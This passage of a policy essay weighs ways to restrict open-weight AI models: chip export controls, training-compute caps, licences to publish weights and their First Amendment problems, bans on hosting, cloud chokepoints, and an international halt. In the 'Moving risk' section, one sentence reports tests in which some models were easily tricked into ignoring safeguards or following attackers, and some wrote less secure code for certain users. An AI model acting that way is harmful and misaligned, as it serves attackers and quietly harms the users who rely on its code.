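The rule does not reach chips made in China, and some analysts doubt that chip controls work at all. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which built highly competitive open models despite the controls by using its computing power more efficiently. But Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. A brake only has to delay the next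 model, even if it doesn't determine who leads. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that the controls caused no delay, since nobody knows what it would have built with more chips.

The rule applies equally to open and closed models, but it treats developers differently by nationality, so it does not slow all open developers. Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open model, can train a successor on as many chips as it can buy.

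The rule may also hurt closed Chinese developers more than open ones, because open developers can leave much of the work of serving customers to other companies. American hosts can run K3.1 Pro for American customers without a licence, so the rule gives a Chinese company another reason to publish its weights.

### The training run

A government could also regulate training directly, by requiring developers to report a large run, pause it for tests or stop at a fixed amount of compute. The EU already requires developers to notify it when they learn that a model will reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies from the start of a run meant to pass 10²⁶.

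These thresholds treat open and closed developers alike because they count training operations. A training run on 25 trillion tokens takes the same number of operations whether the developer later sells access to the model or releases the weights. SB 53 exempts many open developers through its revenue test, which a legislature could drop without changing the compute threshold.

A cap on training compute would also limit substitution, which a brake on closed laboratories alone cannot do. Open developers could catch up with the closed ones, but they would then reach the same cap. The government would have to enforce it against the developer or the data centre, which can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. To hide how much compute it used, a developer would need the data centre's help or several suppliers.

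The cap would weaken over time, however, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose they cut it to a third every year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 10²⁶ FLOP

a year from now, and a cap at 10²⁶ would have delayed it by only a year. In practice the delay might be longer, because laboratories discover some of their better methods through large experiments that the cap would forbid. To keep the same effect, the government would have to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction would bring in more universities and small companies.

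Distillation causes a similar problem, because a small model can be trained on the answers of a large "teacher" model finished before the cap. The diffusion rule counted the teacher's compute toward the small model's total in some cases, but a regulator can only do this if it knows which model was the teacher. A cap on new training also does little about a finished open model that someone improves in many small steps. Every step may be legal if only the new compute counts, but counting the original run too could make it illegal to retrain a large open model for a hospital, even if the retraining takes an afternoon.

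An American cap would also fail to cover foreign developers. It would bind Amazon and Anthropic equally but not Moonshot, which the United States can influence mainly by restricting its access to chips. A low cap without foreign cooperation would therefore replace an advantage for open developers with one for foreign developers.

### The decision to publish

After training and before release, only the developer has the weights, and officials can compel it directly if it has staff or assets in their country. A rule at this point could require the model to pass the same test before the developer offers it as a paid service or publishes its weights.

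The EU comes closest to binding open developers equally for the most capable models, since its systemic-risk duties could leave a developer unable to publish lawfully. China's draft export controls would require a licence for a first upload. The United States has no such rule. Its only export control on weights exempted publication, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the November rule formally removed that control from the control list.

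*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI models, suggests several American systems that licensing could follow, including aircraft type certification and the staged approval of drugs. A regulator that approves an aircraft or drug by mistake can later ground or withdraw it, but it could not recall a model's weights once they were published.

Evasion would do a large company serious harm, because it would have to break the law openly. Individuals are a greater danger, since one employee with access can copy the model's weights and post them anonymously. A licensing system would therefore also have to require good security before release, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

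### Would a licence to publish survive in court?

The US First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission to publish. Requiring a licence to release model weights would be a prior restraint only if weights count as speech.

The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*, from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion, without deadlines or proper court review. The appeal court then withdrew the decision so that it could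 rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

According to Lawfare, the case establishes only that something can be speech even though it is code, so the common summary "code is speech" is mistaken. A court still has to ask whether the particular code expresses anything.

Weights are unlikely to pass that test if it depends on human readers, because nobody can learn an idea by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. The judges in *Bernstein* expressly declined to decide whether even compiled code, which only machines read, had the same protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Developers usually describe the algorithms in papers, which are much closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish.

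Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. It acknowledges that this is contestable. If they are pure speech, rules aimed at them would face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A licensing requirement limited to models that had failed a biological weapons safety test might survive. A ban on every open model above some number of weights would be much harder to defend.

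Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the question is unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system even so. This is sensible because the protections would add little burden. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, allowed only a short delay before a court rules, and made officials justify the restriction. For model weights, that could mean a published test, a deadline of perhaps 30 days and a right to go straight to a judge. The White House has not published its review framework or any such test, though the framework is harder to challenge because it is voluntary.

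A ban on Chinese weights would raise the same First Amendment problem. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, probably has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that the Post Office could not require people to request foreign communist literature before delivering it. An American programmer who wanted to download Kimi K3 could make a similar argument, if weights are speech.

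According to the Harvard Law Review, export law's existing exemption for published material broadly reflects First Amendment values. Chip controls raise fewer First Amendment difficulties because renting a cluster is not obviously speech, which gives lawmakers another reason to apply a brake early.

### The sites that host weights

MacCarthy, who wants to ban models that fail a safety test, argues that a ban is enforceable even after a model's weights are published. People have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against copyright infringement and child pornography. People break those laws, but enforcement pushes the material into places that ordinary users avoid.

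He quotes the reporter Tony Peng for the other side. Peng says that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", so a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the file.

The largest models can take hours rather than minutes to download. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. But a few complete copies are enough to keep a model available. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta used copyright law to have links taken down, but the copies kept circulating. Hosts can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint.

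The timing is worse for foreign models. American officials can require an American developer to submit its model before release, and if the model fails, there are no copies to find. They may have to wait until a foreign model is uploaded before they can test it. MacCarthy's ban on hosts is therefore least effective against foreign developers, even though they are the ones it is most needed for. He recognises part of this, and says that the real problem lies with facilities, companies and customers outside American jurisdiction.

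Whether Peng's objection is decisive depends on the purpose of the ban. He is largely right if the ban is meant to stop a criminal gang from using a model for cyberattacks. But if it is meant to stop open developers from taking the place of closed laboratories that have been slowed down, it can mostly succeed by stopping legitimate companies, because they are the customers who would pay for the replacement. A bank will not download an illegal model from a file-sharing network to save on its AI bill, and investors will not finance a developer whose main customers cannot lawfully use its product.

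The same ban would take the model away from defenders. If the law had required Hugging Face to delete its copy of GLM 5.2, it could not have used the model to investigate the July break-in, while the attackers could have kept theirs.

No existing measure provides an example of a ban on hosting model weights in practice, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't cover sites that only host weights. Just Security argues against using American export controls to restrict open-weight models, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

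In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could carry it out, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The June export order makes the last question more pressing, because it cut off foreign customers of Fable and Mythos but not foreign users of open weights. A government that has seen this has a reason to protect its access to open weights by refusing to join an American ban. If it refused, copies on servers in that country would remain legal.

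### Clouds and companies that run the models

American export law generally doesn't cover published weights, so a chokepoint of the kind Khawam recommends has to be something else users need, such as chips or rented computing to run them on, or technical help.

Cloud companies are the obvious choice to enforce a ban on models as large as Kimi K3, because few people own the hardware to run one. A law could forbid these companies to offer a banned model in their catalogues, which would be easy to check. Stopping customers from renting an empty server and installing the weights themselves would be harder. Cloud companies would have to at least check who their customers are, or inspect what they run, which many businesses would refuse to accept.

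Evasion is therefore harder for larger models. Running K3 secretly requires buying or renting expensive hardware under a false name, or finding a foreign provider, while a small model such as Olmicro runs on a laptop. As methods improve, smaller models will probably gain dangerous abilities, and controls on clouds will become less effective.

Truth on the Market, which recommends dropping export controls that fail, prefers this point for a different reason. It argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. Those companies can help when they host an open model for others, but not when an attacker runs the model alone.

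China's filing rules cover any chatbot offered to the mainland public, no matter who made the weights. The American bans on DeepSeek in government also bind the user of a model rather than its developer, but they apply much more narrowly. Neither set of rules stops the development of open models, but both can limit the market for them.

### Moving risk instead of reducing it

Critics argue that restrictions mostly change which models people use. If an American law made it difficult to publish a good open model, they say, developers would use a Chinese one instead. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as already the global default for open weights. It cites government tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring safeguards or following an attacker's instructions. Several of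 the Chinese models also wrote less secure code for certain users.

Gupta, Fuller and Speer, who wrote the institute's paper, blame this partly on American laboratories, whose open releases are voluntary and irregular, so companies can't plan around them. They propose that Congress give the leading laboratories the antitrust safe harbour they want, a guarantee that they won't be punished for working together against security threats, including theft and distillation. In return, any laboratory that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

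The proposal requires open models to pass testing before release, and in that respect it is stricter than the White House review. Its main attraction is that users would get a tested American alternative to Kimi or Qwen. Competition between the companies hosting the model would push its price towards the cost of computing.

The proposal would have mixed effects as part of a brake. Better cooperation against distillation would make it harder for other developers to copy new closed models, but every scheduled release would give those developers a stronger model to build on without copying secretly. The proposal would also commit laboratories to publishing when the government might want fewer releases, unless the evaluators could hold a model back. Chinese developers would remain free to publish whatever they liked.

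The argument that restrictions move risk rather than reduce it is convincing for a unilateral ban on ordinary open models, which would take away American models but leave Chinese ones available to download. It is less convincing for a model clearly more dangerous than anything already public. If no foreign developer has an equivalent, stopping its publication reduces risk, at least until someone else catches up.

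### An international halt

Calls for a general halt have mostly ignored the difference between open and closed models. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A statement from October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Neither made an exception for developers who publish their models' weights.

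Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a much more detailed draft treaty in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of large groups of chips. The cap would bind Moonshot and OpenAI equally. K3.1 Pro's training would exceed it after about 1.6 trillion tokens, less than a third of what Ai2 used for Olmicro.

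After a halt, thousands of people would still have existing open models such as K3 and could keep improving them. Tracking chips would detect large efforts to do so, but not small ones. If the last open models released before a halt were more capable, people could do more with them without violating it.

If two governments promised that their companies would not publish models above a certain capability, each could detect a violation by downloading the model and testing it. A promise to stop secret training in closed laboratories would be harder to check. There would be no published model to test, so governments would need inspections or reliable counts of chips.

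The United States and China planned to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, since the two countries' police already work together against child-abuse networks and scam centres. It is unclear whether the talks have dealt with open weights. iNews24 reported that the United States issued its rule on rented chips shortly before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. A dispute over chips could make an agreement on models harder to reach, or give both sides something to bargain with.

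If the United States and China agreed to hold back certain open models, China could do so more easily at home, because its draft catalogue would let officials refuse a licence before a developer uploads a model. The American government would need a new law or regulation, and would probably have to defend it in court.
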